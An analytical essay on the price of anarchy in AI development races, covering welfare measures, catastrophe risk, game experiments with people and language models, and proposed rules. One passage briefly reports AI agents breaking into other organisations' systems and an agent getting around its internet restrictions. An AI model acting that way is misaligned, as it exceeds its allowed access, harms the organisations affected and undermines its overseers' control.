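*Invariant Price of Anarchy* (Shilov, He and colleagues, 2025) gives a traffic example in which all drivers have to cross an access road before they choose a route. If we put a ten-minute access road in front of Pigou's two roads, the total travel time rises from 1,000 minutes to 11,000 at equilibrium and from 750 to 10,750 at the optimum. The price of anarchy falls from 1.33 to 1.02, although the drivers still waste 250 minutes in total.

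Their remedy is to measure from each driver's reservation cost, the point at which that driver would rather stay at home. Suppose Pigou's drivers would stay at home if the trip took more than 2 minutes. Compared with that limit, they save a total of 1,000 minutes in equilibrium and 1,250 at the optimum, a ratio of 1.25. Adding the access road raises the limit to 12 minutes but leaves the savings and the ratio unchanged. If the original limit were 5 minutes instead of 2, however, the ratio would be 1.06. The method keeps an irrelevant constant from changing the result, but it requires finding out what the drivers' limit is.

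Choosing a zero is hard for AI. A driver who stays at home avoids the traffic, but a developer that gives up its research can still suffer a catastrophe caused by a rival, so its payoff from withdrawing depends on what the others do. Setting zero at a world without advanced AI can make the total negative, because in Polborn's model two competitors can end up worse off than if the technology were impossible. Zero could also be set at extinction, but this can change the ratio a lot. If extinction were 10 below the original zero in the assurance game, the ratio would be 1.27 instead of 4.

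### Adding up unlike payoffs

A player's payoffs describe what it prefers, including which gambles it would accept. Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by 3 doesn't change what that player would do, but it can change which outcome has the highest total payoff.

Suppose we add 1 to every payoff in the original prisoner's dilemma. Two careful companies then get 3 each, two racing companies get 2 each, and a company that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. The price of anarchy is 6/4, or 1.5. If we multiply company A's payoffs by 3, the two companies together get 12 if both are careful, 8 if both race, and 13 if only A races. The best joint plan is now for A to race while B holds back, and the ratio rises to 13/8, or about 1.63. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani report the same two ratios for their own example in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026).

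They replace the sum with Nash welfare, which multiplies the players' gains over a baseline. Mutual care is then worth 3 × 3 = 9 and mutual racing 2 × 2 = 4, a ratio of 9/4. Multiplying A's payoffs by 3 turns these into 27 and 12, so the ratio stays at 9/4 and mutual care is still the best plan. (The square root of the product, which is easier to compare with ordinary ratios, gives 1.5.)

Among the bounds Shilov and colleagues prove for this measure, the ratio is at most 2 if each player picks one resource and its payoff is inversely proportional to the number of players there. The ten laboratories that duplicated each other's research fit this description, and their ratio was 1.9 when we added up their payoffs. Multiplying the payoffs instead favours spreading the gains, even if the total is smaller. The best plan then puts four laboratories on the big problem, where they get 2.5 each, and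 leaves three small problems unsolved. After taking the tenth root, the ratio is 1.44.

The new measure still requires a baseline, a weight for each player, and that every other outcome leave every player better off than the baseline. All three are open to dispute in an AI race. If an outcome leaves even one state no better off than the baseline, the product is zero however well the other states do. Equal weights for the United States and China would count the two governments equally but not their individual citizens, and would give people in other countries no weight.

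The choice can decide which policy looks better. In the 2025 paper, Shilov and colleagues calculate the price of anarchy for two travellers, one who mainly wants to save time and one who cares more about distance and money, with and without a toll on a congested road:

| Toll | Adding the savings | Multiplying the savings | Counting only the worse-off traveller |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1.055 | 1.134 | 1.143 |
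| **4** | 1.086 | 1.057 | 1.143 |

A planner who compared the options by the sum of the travellers' savings would leave the road free, while one who used the product would charge the toll. Someone concerned only with the worse-off traveller would see no difference between the two. People could disagree about a limit on AI research in the same way, since it burdens some companies and countries far more than others.

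The number of players is uncertain too. If governments merged five laboratories into two national projects, the ratio in the contest where effort produces nothing useful would drop from 5 to 2, with no change in the technology. A slowdown by today's leaders could also attract companies that otherwise had no hope of catching up, and the leaders' best joint plan may fail once those companies enter.

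### When one number decides the result

Suppose that mutual racing in the original prisoner's dilemma also carries a small probability of a catastrophe in which the public would lose 1,000. Mutual care is safe and still worth 4.

| Probability of catastrophe | Welfare if both race | Price of anarchy | Absolute loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **0.05%** | 1.5 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| **0.1%** | 1 | 4 | 3 |
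| **0.19%** | 0.1 | 40 | 3.9 |
| **0.2%** | 0 | undefined | 4 |
| **1%** | −8 | undefined | 12 |

The ratio rises sharply as welfare approaches zero, while the absolute loss rises steadily. If the catastrophe would cause a loss of a million instead, the ratio becomes undefined at a probability of 0.0002%, which is too small for anyone to distinguish from zero. If the loss has no upper limit, any probability above zero can be enough to make the ratio undefined, no matter how careful the estimates of profits and market shares are.

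Averaging expert opinions doesn't help much, because the result depends on whether we average the ratios or the probabilities. If one expert puts the probability at 0.05% and another at 0.19%, the average of their two ratios is about 21, but the ratio calculated from their average probability is 5.

A ratio of costs can hide a large risk. In the total-effort game with three developers, the ratio moved closer to 1 as the catastrophe got worse.

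Disagreement about probability can even change whether a race causes any loss. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers a planner who can use an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a constant yearly risk of human extinction. The planner stops using it when the value of a year of life reaches the growth rate divided by the risk. For an average American today, a year of life is worth about 6 years of consumption. Under log utility, a standard assumption in economics, this value rises by 1 for every ten years of 10% growth.

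With a risk of 1% a year, the planner should stop using the AI when the value reaches 10, which takes 40 years. Over those 40 years, consumption grows 55-fold and the probability of extinction is 33%. With a risk of 2% a year, the planner should stop at a value of 5, but the value is already 6, so the planner shouldn't use the AI at all. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, and they are close enough that reasonable people could hold either.

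Suppose competition leads to 40 years of use whatever the risk. If extinction counts as zero, the price of anarchy is 1 at a yearly risk of 1%, 1.34 at 2% and about 2 at 3%. A ban would avoid the whole loss at 2%, but at 1% it would cause a loss of about a tenth of attainable welfare.

How quickly extra consumption loses value matters as much as the risk. In a version where utility levels off towards a maximum, the planner who faces a 1% risk stops after 4.5 years instead of 40. Jones also considers a single gamble that brings either extinction or immediate infinite consumption. Under log utility, the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction, because infinite consumption is infinitely valuable. When utility has a maximum, the planner accepts a risk of up to about 7%. An unbounded benefit can therefore determine the result almost regardless of the risk, as an unbounded loss can.

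### Whose optimum?

Many of the ratios for AI races use the developers' joint payoff as the benchmark, because it is the easiest to calculate. Measured this way, ordinary price competition looks extremely harmful. Suppose that two companies sell the same product, which costs nothing to supply, to 100 customers who value it at anything from $0 to $100, spread evenly. Competition drives the price to zero and the companies earn nothing. Together they could charge $50 and earn $2,500, so their price of anarchy is unbounded. But customers gain $5,000 when the product is free, while customers and companies together gain only $3,750 when it costs $50. Developers who agree to slow down may also be agreeing to compete less, and a benchmark of joint profit counts both as improvements.

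When the benchmark includes the public, the best speed can be much lower than the one companies choose. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that society should adopt a risky general-purpose technology gradually. In their model, the technology may turn out to be harmful, and an industry that has adopted it may be unable to go back. Suppose an industry produces 1 a year with the old technology and 1.2 with the new one. The old technology improves by 1% a year and the new one by 3%. If the new technology turns out to be harmful, it does damage of 2.4 a year, growing as the technology improves, and the industry has an even chance of being stuck with it.

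At a discount rate of 5%, a planner using Acemoglu and Lensman's formula would adopt only if the yearly risk of such a discovery were below 0.47%. A company that made the same calculation but bore only half the damage would adopt at any risk below 1.6%. If the new technology improved by 4% a year instead of 3%, the planner's limit would fall to 0.28%, because the possible damage would also grow faster. A more promising technology can therefore justify a slower start. The case for waiting partly depends on the assumption that society learns about the danger over time, however few industries use the technology. If people could learn only by using it, they would learn less by waiting.

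Delay also does harm, because people keep dying of diseases that advanced AI might cure. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average, but could expect about 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it at once would then raise average life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97%.

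The arithmetic is correct, since 3% of 1,400 is 42, but it assumes that very long lives for a few fully compensate for the early deaths of everyone else. Bostrom adds models in which extra years gradually lose value, and these favour more caution. He also warns that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Häggström nonetheless reads the paper as an argument for acceleration and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

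Choosing a date is more informative than choosing between now and never. Let $m_0$ be the yearly death rate before launch, $m_1$ the rate after a successful launch, and $r$ the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom's formula for the best date amounts to launching once the risk of killing everyone has fallen to

$$\frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}$$

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and safety work cuts it by 10% a year. The best date then depends heavily on whose interests count. The last row uses the same reasoning for someone who cares only about humanity's survival and thinks that other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year:

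| Whose interests count | Risk at launch | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| **A person with 10 years to live** | 48% | 4 months |
| **A person with 40 years to live** | 19% | 9 years |
| **A person with 80 years to live** | 10% | 15 years |
| **Humanity as a whole** | 0.9% | 38 years |

*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) similarly concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than is best for humanity.

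Suppose a race leads to a launch today, at a risk of 50%. People with 40 years to live can expect 700 years of life, compared with about 910 if the launch came on the date best for them, so the ratio is 1.3. For someone who counts only humanity's survival, the ratio is 1.9. The 38-year delay that suits that person would leave the people with 40 years to live with an expected 565 years or so, which is worse for them than the race. A common rule can therefore delay the launch too long for people alive today, even if it is exactly right for humanity's long-term survival.

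### Other ways to report the loss

The absolute loss is the best total minus the total in the worst equilibrium. In the assurance game, it stays at 6 wherever we set the zero, and it remains defined when welfare is zero or negative. That makes it the right figure for deciding whether an agreement is worth its cost. If mutual care required inspections that cost the two companies 5 in total, they would still gain from the agreement, but they would lose if the inspections cost 7. The absolute loss requires a common unit, and a very large assumed catastrophe can dominate it too.

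Measuring the gap in the probability of catastrophe avoids putting a value on lives. It can also reveal a danger that a payoff ratio makes look small. In Gan's milder scenario, the ratio is 1.2, but the gap is 21 percentage points. The gap is most useful to people outside the race, who bear the risk without sharing the profits. But it ignores the benefits of AI, so if AI is the only danger it counts, a permanent halt always looks best.

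Months of delay are easier to observe than probabilities, and a government can write them into a rule. In Gan's main scenario, the gap between racing and the common rule is 51 months. But a month of delay reduces risk more at some stages than at others. Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists and before its developers deploy it, because researchers can then test the system itself. Two plans with the same finishing date can carry different risks, as Gan's two 30-month plans did.

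The price of stability can show whether the best outcome could last without anyone enforcing it. Adding 10 to every payoff in the assurance game leaves it at 1. When it is above 1, its size is as unreliable as that of the price of anarchy. Adding 10 to every payoff in the original prisoner's dilemma lowers it from 2 to 1.09 without changing the companies' incentives.

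## Do people, AI models and companies behave as the models predict?

The price of anarchy describes a real race only if the players end up at an equilibrium. Most models assume that each player works out its best reply to the others. Real companies may instead copy whatever seems to work for their rivals, and people in experiments sometimes neither work out a best reply nor copy others.

### Copying what succeeds

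Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model a race in which strategies spread by imitation. Two players compete to complete $W$ development steps first. A safe player moves at speed 1, and its precautions reduce its payoff every round. An unsafe player skips the precautions and moves at a higher speed $s$. Whoever finishes first gets a large prize $B$, and players who finish together split it. But a player who is always unsafe has a probability $p$ of a setback in which it loses everything it has earned. In the basic version, the setback harms only that player.

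Each of the 100 players follows a fixed strategy. From time to time, a player compares its average payoff with another player's, and it is more likely to copy the other's strategy the further ahead the other player is. Players also occasionally switch strategies at random, so a strategy that has died out can come back.

When the prize is so large that earnings along the way hardly matter, the payoffs are simple. An unsafe player finishes in fewer rounds, so the prize is worth $s$ times as much to it per round. In units of $B/W$, a player's payoff per round is:

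| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player is safe** | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Player is unsafe** | $(1-p)s$ | $(1-p)s/2$ |

Two safe players do better than two unsafe ones if $p$ is above $1-1/s$. But imitation favours safety only if safe players earn more in a population split evenly between the two strategies. This requires $1/2 > 3(1-p)s/2$, or $p > 1-1/(3s)$.

If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, the population gradually becomes unsafe, although everyone would earn more if all were safe. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and argue that safety rules help only there. Below 33%, the players are better off being unsafe, and above 78%, imitation leads to safety without rules.

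The payoff of two safe players divided by that of two unsafe ones is $1/[(1-p)s]$. For any $s$, this ratio rises from 1 at the bottom of the dilemma zone to 3 at the top. Mutual unsafe play remains a Nash equilibrium above the zone, so the price of anarchy keeps growing and reaches 6.7 at a risk of 90%. But at that risk a population of imitators would play safe most of the time, so the ratio would greatly overstate the population's loss.

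A distant prize can have the opposite effect and make players so careful that they earn less. Suppose that each round brings in customers worth 4, which two players split in proportion to their speed, and that a safe player spends 1 on safety. Each round, customers have an even chance of discovering an unsafe player's shortcuts and abandoning it, which leaves the whole market to a safe rival. With a 20% risk of a setback, two safe players earn 1 each per round and two unsafe players earn 1.2 each. But a player earns more by being safe, whichever kind of rival it faces, so the population becomes safe and earns less. These figures count only the developers' earnings, and customers might well prefer the safe outcome.

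Han and colleagues also find that the dilemma zone grows with the number of teams in a race, because an unsafe team becomes more likely to win. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) varies who competes with whom. When every player has the same number of rivals, the results stay much the same. When a few players have many rivals and most have only a few, unsafe play becomes rarer at almost every level of risk. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could therefore concentrate on the few players with many rivals. However, most of their simulated populations have about a thousand players, while only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI.

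### What people did

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports how people played a version of this race. The researchers recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each played against one rival for at least five rounds, with a 20% chance that the race would end after the fifth round and after each later one. A safe choice moved a player forward by one step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2. Only the winner then risked a setback that would take away all their earnings from the race. Depending on the treatment, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90% for a winner who had always made the unsafe choice, and proportionally lower for one who had sometimes made the safe choice.

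The paper gives the expected payoffs of players who are always safe or always unsafe but doesn't calculate a price of anarchy. The ratios below are arithmetic based on those payoffs:

| Risk if always unsafe | Payoff to each if both are safe | Payoff to each if both are unsafe | Equilibria | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 61.2 | Both unsafe | 1 | 1 |
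| **30%** | 59 | 47.6 | Both unsafe | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| **60%** | 59 | 27.2 | Both unsafe, or both safe | 2.17 | 1 |
| **90%** | 59 | 6.8 | Both unsafe, or both safe | 8.68 | 1 |
| **95%** | 59 | 3.4 | Both safe | 1 | 1 |

A player that always plays safe against an unsafe rival loses the race but keeps 5.4 points. When the risk is above about 92%, that is more than it could expect from playing unsafe too, so mutual unsafe play is no longer an equilibrium. The price of anarchy rises to almost 11 just below that risk and drops to 1 above it.

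The paper also lets players respond to each other by adding two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. Always playing safe is then not part of any equilibrium at the three risks in the experiment, because a rival can make one unsafe move, play safe from then on, and win by half a step with hardly any risk. At a risk of 60%, only unsafe equilibria remain, so the price of stability rises from 1 to 2.17.

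At a 90% risk, the only equilibrium is for both players to start safe and then copy each other, which keeps both safe throughout and lowers the price of anarchy to 1. Against an unsafe rival, a player with this strategy stays half a step behind, never faces the setback, and earns about 16.6 points, compared with an expected 6.8 if it had been unsafe from the start. Coming second is therefore better at this risk. That is hard to imagine in a real race where the winner's accident could also ruin the loser.

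The participants didn't behave like this. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reconstructed the paper's evolutionary model, which uses the same four strategies, and compared its predictions with other players' choices. The last column here gives the experiment's own figures for people, from the second round on:

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices predicted | Unsafe choices by people |
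|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 99.2% | 64% |
| **60%** | 98.0% | 56% |
| **90%** | 1.9% | 56% |

The predictions assume that players strongly prefer to copy more successful strategies. The model fits people's behaviour best when imitation is much weaker, so that a 10-point advantage raises a strategy's chance of being copied from 50% to only 52.5%. With imitation this weak, the model describes noisy behaviour fairly well, but payoffs have much less influence on which strategy wins than the theory claims.

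Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would be safer at a risk of 90% than at 60%, and that people's willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, would be related to their unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. The higher rate of unsafe play at 10% is also uncertain. The researchers added the 10% treatment later, and its participants came from a different mix of countries. The difference is not statistically significant after adjusting for such factors.

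The finding in the paper's title came from looking for other patterns afterwards. The clearest pattern was that people tended to match their rivals. When a player's own last choice was safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe, enough to raise a 50% chance to 65%. In another analysis, which allows for some pairs being less safe than others throughout, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance.

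The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just been safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a third higher for each step a player was behind. This result is barely significant, and it isn't significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first choice. For players who had just been unsafe, the pattern reversed, and those further ahead were more likely to be unsafe again. Unsafe choices are also what put a player ahead, so the effects of position and habit are hard to separate. The paper warns that these associations don't establish causes.

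Restraint in a repeated game relies on this kind of matching, but matching also lets one unsafe move set off others. The experiment can't show whether people would be more careful to protect someone else, because a setback hurt only the person who took the risk.

### What AI models did

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same two-player race. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, compared with 56% for people. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

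AI models and people can have similar averages but behave very differently. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but its choices depended little on its rival's last move. When Pham and colleagues predicted each player's next choice from five facts about the race, the rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. People also differed from each other far more than repeated runs of most models did.

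The AI models also differed in how they responded to risk. Gemini 3 Flash was always unsafe at a maximum risk of 10%, and unsafe 54% of the time at 90%. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 12% to 15% of the time at every level. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe almost every time at low risk and almost never at high risk. This is close to the switch that the evolutionary model predicts, which people didn't make. In races with three to five players, neither of the two AI models tested became steadily more or less safe as the number of rivals grew.

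A change in the instructions could outweigh all of this. Describing the company's executive as a risk-taker rather than very cautious raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that let AI agents make such decisions could therefore get almost any level of caution by changing a sentence in their instructions.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 37% of those that required working out the current state of the race and 17% of those that required calculating an expected payoff. The seven models in the main comparison didn't take this test, so their caution or recklessness may not reflect any calculation of the risks. Pham and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory.

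In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from 2024 and 2025 on a much wider range of situations. They used GPT-5.1 to turn entries in a database of AI risks into 1,535 short scenarios, each with the structure of a simple two-player game. In one, a defence minister decides whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. Claude 4.5 Opus chose to limit them, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate. Each model played both sides, and the researchers counted how often its two choices gave the highest total payoff.

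The models managed this in 61% of all scenarios. The results for prisoner's dilemmas and assurance games, which the benchmark calls stag hunts, are the most relevant to AI races:

| Model | Best joint outcome in prisoner's dilemmas | Best joint outcome in assurance games |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude 4.5 Opus** | 98% | 70% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 59% | 31% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 18% | 85% |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 2% | 20% |
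| **Average of all 15** | 47% | 57% |

Gemini 3 Flash came closest to how selfish players would behave and cooperated mostly in the assurance games. Claude 4.5 Opus almost always cooperated in the dilemma but missed the best outcome in 30% of the assurance games. GPT-5.2 did better in the dilemma than in the assurance game, the reverse of what the theory suggests.

Being careful 47% of the time on average would still prevent much of the loss. If both companies in the original prisoner's dilemma were careful that often and raced otherwise, their average total would be 2.94. The best possible total, 4, is 1.36 times that and twice the equilibrium total. The ratio of 1.36 isn't a price of anarchy, because either company could gain by racing more often, so they aren't in equilibrium.

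The models' restraint depended heavily on how the games were presented. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories from the prisoner's dilemmas and showed only the payoffs, the models chose the selfish equilibrium 91% of the time on average. Adding the numbers to the stories of prisoner's dilemmas and games of chicken made the best joint outcomes about 11 percentage points less common. A government that asked a model for advice on a race might therefore get a different answer if it attached a payoff table.

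Cobben and colleagues also added arrangements such as binding contracts or a trusted mediator to the scenarios. With six of the models, the mediator helped most, raising the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points. But in games of chicken, telling a model that the other side had promised to hold back often made it race. Mutual crashes rose from 6% to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts. In chicken, racing is the best reply to a player who holds back, so a promise to hold back can encourage the other side to race.

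### What experts and companies did

Role-playing exercises put people in positions closer to those of real decision makers. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, an exercise in which participants act for AI companies and governments. Races made the simulated world less stable, and players repeatedly reached international agreements that were hard to maintain. This fits models in which restraint is possible but fragile. However, the evidence is the facilitators' observations, and their rules may have encouraged the patterns they saw.

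Companies' real decisions in 2026 had much higher stakes, but each of them fits several models. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. That resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race between teams, where a larger lead lets the leader be safer. It also fits Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, where a firm that is level with a racing rival doesn't avoid any danger by slowing down alone. A company would also drop such a pledge in a prisoner's dilemma, or in an assurance game if it didn't trust its rivals.

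The July statement by employees also fits both games. Signing it was a small sacrifice for the employees compared with giving up a lead, and most of them don't decide how fast their company moves.

The pauses that followed are harder to reconcile with a simple prisoner's dilemma, in which no company slows down alone. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

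In September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that the company was pausing training and other work in which its most capable models used tools. OpenAI also shelved a model it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

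These pauses fit models in which a developer bears much of the harm from its own accidents, as in Tsoy's market for safer products. Both companies had reason to fear lawsuits, regulation and lost customers, whatever their rivals did. The pauses don't show that either company would accept a long delay to protect the public. In Gan's main calibration, falling two weeks behind a rival lowers a laboratory's odds of beating it by only about 3%, so even a company in a fierce race could pause for that long and lose little.

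In September, Amodei proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators without waiting for other companies. ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match that commitment. One would expect such matching in an assurance game or a repeated game, and evaluators could help each company see whether its rivals were keeping their word.

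But a company loses much less speed by admitting evaluators than by slowing down, and neither company promised to slow down alone. The same is true of the voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors that six technology companies signed at the White House later that month. A company in a prisoner's dilemma could make all these commitments and still race. The leading companies might also welcome a common slowdown because it would protect their position, even if they thought a catastrophe unlikely.

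## Which rules would reduce the loss?

The promises AI companies made in 2026 left each company free to set its own speed. To reduce the loss from a race, a rule has to change something that makes developers hurry. It can shrink the prize for winning, penalize speed, or make each developer bear more of the harm it causes. If a good equilibrium exists, a rule can also help developers move to it from a bad one by giving them enough trust in each other, without changing the payoffs.

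Gan's model of three laboratories makes it possible to compare several rules with an unrestricted race and with a common rule on research:

| Rule | Share of compute for capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 50% | 75% |
| **One laboratory holds itself to 0.06%** | 35% at the other two | 57% |
| **All put 25% of compute into safety research, instead of 5%** | 75% | 54% |
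| **The prize shrinks by two thirds** | 8% | 49% |
| **Each counts all the hazard it creates** | 3.1% | 33% |
| **All publish their capability findings at once** | 0.06% | 6% |
| **Common rule** | 0.06% | 6% |

Gan calculates the results for a smaller prize and for fully counted hazard only to test the model, but real rules could aim at the same changes. A law could, for example, charge each laboratory for the losses its research is expected to impose on the other two. Laboratories would have to pay the charge in advance, because in this model a catastrophe wipes out every laboratory's stake and leaves nobody to sue. The charge would have to be larger to cover the public's losses as well, which none of these laboratories counts.

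### Restraint by one laboratory

If one laboratory adopts the research share set by the common rule, its rivals reduce their own shares only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls by 18 percentage points, which is 27% of the reduction under the common rule. A milder limit adopted by one laboratory also achieves a similar fraction of the reduction it would produce if all three adopted it. If one laboratory limits its share to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do.

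Rivals could even speed up when one laboratory slows down a little. They become more likely to win, so each gains more from a further month's lead. But each also has a larger expected stake, and the gain is smaller in proportion to it. With three laboratories, the second effect outweighs the first only if the prize is worth more than three times the business that each would have anyway. Gan sets the prize at exactly three times that business, so rivals don't react to very small changes. With a smaller prize, they would speed up if one laboratory slowed down slightly.

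### What if everyone published everything?

Full and immediate publication slows the laboratories as much as a common rule does, without any limit on research. If every laboratory receives every capability finding at once, none can get ahead, so a laboratory can no longer win the prize by being faster. Publication also changes how much of the hazard a laboratory takes into account, because its research now moves a frontier that all three share. Its contribution has a third of the effect on the arrival date and a third of the effect on the total hazard. These effects are in the same proportion as for the industry as a whole, so each laboratory wants the speed that is best for all three.

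Gan lists several reasons why publication would work less well in practice than in the model. A laboratory that delays publication has a head start until it publishes, and at Gan's main setting, a three-month lead raises its odds of beating a rival by about a quarter. Laboratories could also keep some research private, which would give them a reason to race again. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read whatever the laboratories published. A rule that slowed three American companies by making them publish their methods might therefore add competitors to the race.

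### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company agreed to monitor what its models can do and whether they pursue the goals their developers intend, and to have an internal team check that these controls work. Each also agreed to bring in an independent outside auditor and to have an independent board committee oversee the results. The companies will meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on how fast anyone develops AI.

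Gan concludes that the audits won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from speeding up, but they could make development safer at a given speed. To gauge how much they might help, Gan estimates the effect of raising the share of compute that every laboratory uses for safety research from 5% to 25%. The risk falls from 75% to 54%. The drop is limited partly because the laboratories respond to the lower danger by putting all their remaining compute into capability research and none into serving customers. If the laboratories used the same share for safety and also followed a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4%.

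That is probably a generous estimate of what the Accord could do through safety spending, since its text doesn't require any particular amount. But Gan's model can't measure how well audits work, and it leaves out the trust that outside auditors could create in an assurance game. Auditors would build more trust if they also checked how much compute goes into capability research and told the other companies. The Accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results. The signatories say it may make sense to turn the four commitments into law. Such a law would make the audits binding but still let each company choose its own speed.

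### A smaller prize

A windfall clause is a promise by AI developers to give away much of any extremely large profits they make from AI. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly to share the benefits. Bova and colleagues show that it could also make a race safer.

They use Armstrong and colleagues' race between teams, in which the leading team can't afford a safety level above its lead divided by the enmity between teams. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5. The leader then chooses a safety of 0.4, which means a 60% risk of disaster. Now suppose that the winner must give away a share $\tau$ of the prize, and that every team values a donated dollar at 80 cents. The loser gets as much out of the donation as the winner does, so losing isn't as bad as before. The enmity that matters for the teams' decisions falls to

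$$0.5 \times \frac{1-\tau}{1-0.2\tau}$$

If $\tau$ is about 65%, this comes to 0.2, and the leader can choose complete safety. Even though the leader gives away most of the prize, its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.87 because it avoids the disaster. The other team's payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.70. Even if the teams valued a donated dollar at only 30 cents, the leader would gain from a clause strong enough to make it completely safe.

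The clause is more attractive to the teams when the race is more dangerous. In a race between five equally matched teams with an enmity of 1, where a disaster is 83% likely, each team can expect only a thirtieth of the prize. All five would gain by pledging the whole prize before they know who is ahead, as long as they valued a donated dollar at more than about 3 cents.

The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs it. This rule keeps a company from staying out while the others bind themselves, but it also lets any company block the agreement. A leader so far ahead that it can already choose complete safety would lose by signing, for instance, although in this model such a race isn't dangerous anyway. A more serious problem is that a company with an overwhelmingly powerful AI might be able to ignore its promise. Bova and colleagues find that companies rarely want to drop the clause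 once they learn who is ahead, but this covers their incentives during the race, not after someone has won.

The benefit is smaller in Gan's model. Taking away two thirds of the prize still leaves a 49% risk, because the laboratories keep competing for the rest and each takes only a third of the hazard into account.

### Dearer compute

Governments can also make it more expensive to develop AI quickly, for example by taxing chips, but safety research needs chips too. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines when a higher price for computing power makes a race safer. In its model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning but may also make its system harder to keep safe.

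If a developer uses $X_p$ units of compute for performance and $X_s$ for safety, then

$$\text{performance} = B X_p^{\beta} \qquad \text{safety} = \frac{A X_s^{\alpha}}{\text{performance}^{\theta}}$$

where safety is the odds of avoiding a disaster. When a developer cuts both uses by 1%, the loss of safety research lowers safety by about $\alpha$%. The weaker system is easier to control, which raises safety by about $\theta\beta$%. Between identical developers, dearer compute therefore makes the race safer only if $\theta\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, or

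$$\theta > \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5, so the dividing line is at $\theta = 1$, and a developer has an 80% chance (odds of 4 to 1) of avoiding a disaster. If a higher price makes it halve its compute for both uses, that chance rises to 85% when $\theta$ is 2 and falls to 77% when $\theta$ is 0.5. Jensen and colleagues tested the condition by computing equilibria for many combinations of values, and they don't claim to have proved it. They also don't estimate $\theta$ for real systems, so we can't tell from their result whether a tax on chips would help today. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, scarcer resources raise the risk when there are few firms, which is another reason for caution.

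A government could instead give cheap compute to one developer. If the subsidy is large enough, rivals can't keep up, so the favoured developer can spend heavily on safety. Jensen and colleagues find that the risk of disaster can then fall as low as the government likes. This holds only if the developer cares about winning and not about performance for its own sake. A small subsidy can make the race more dangerous.

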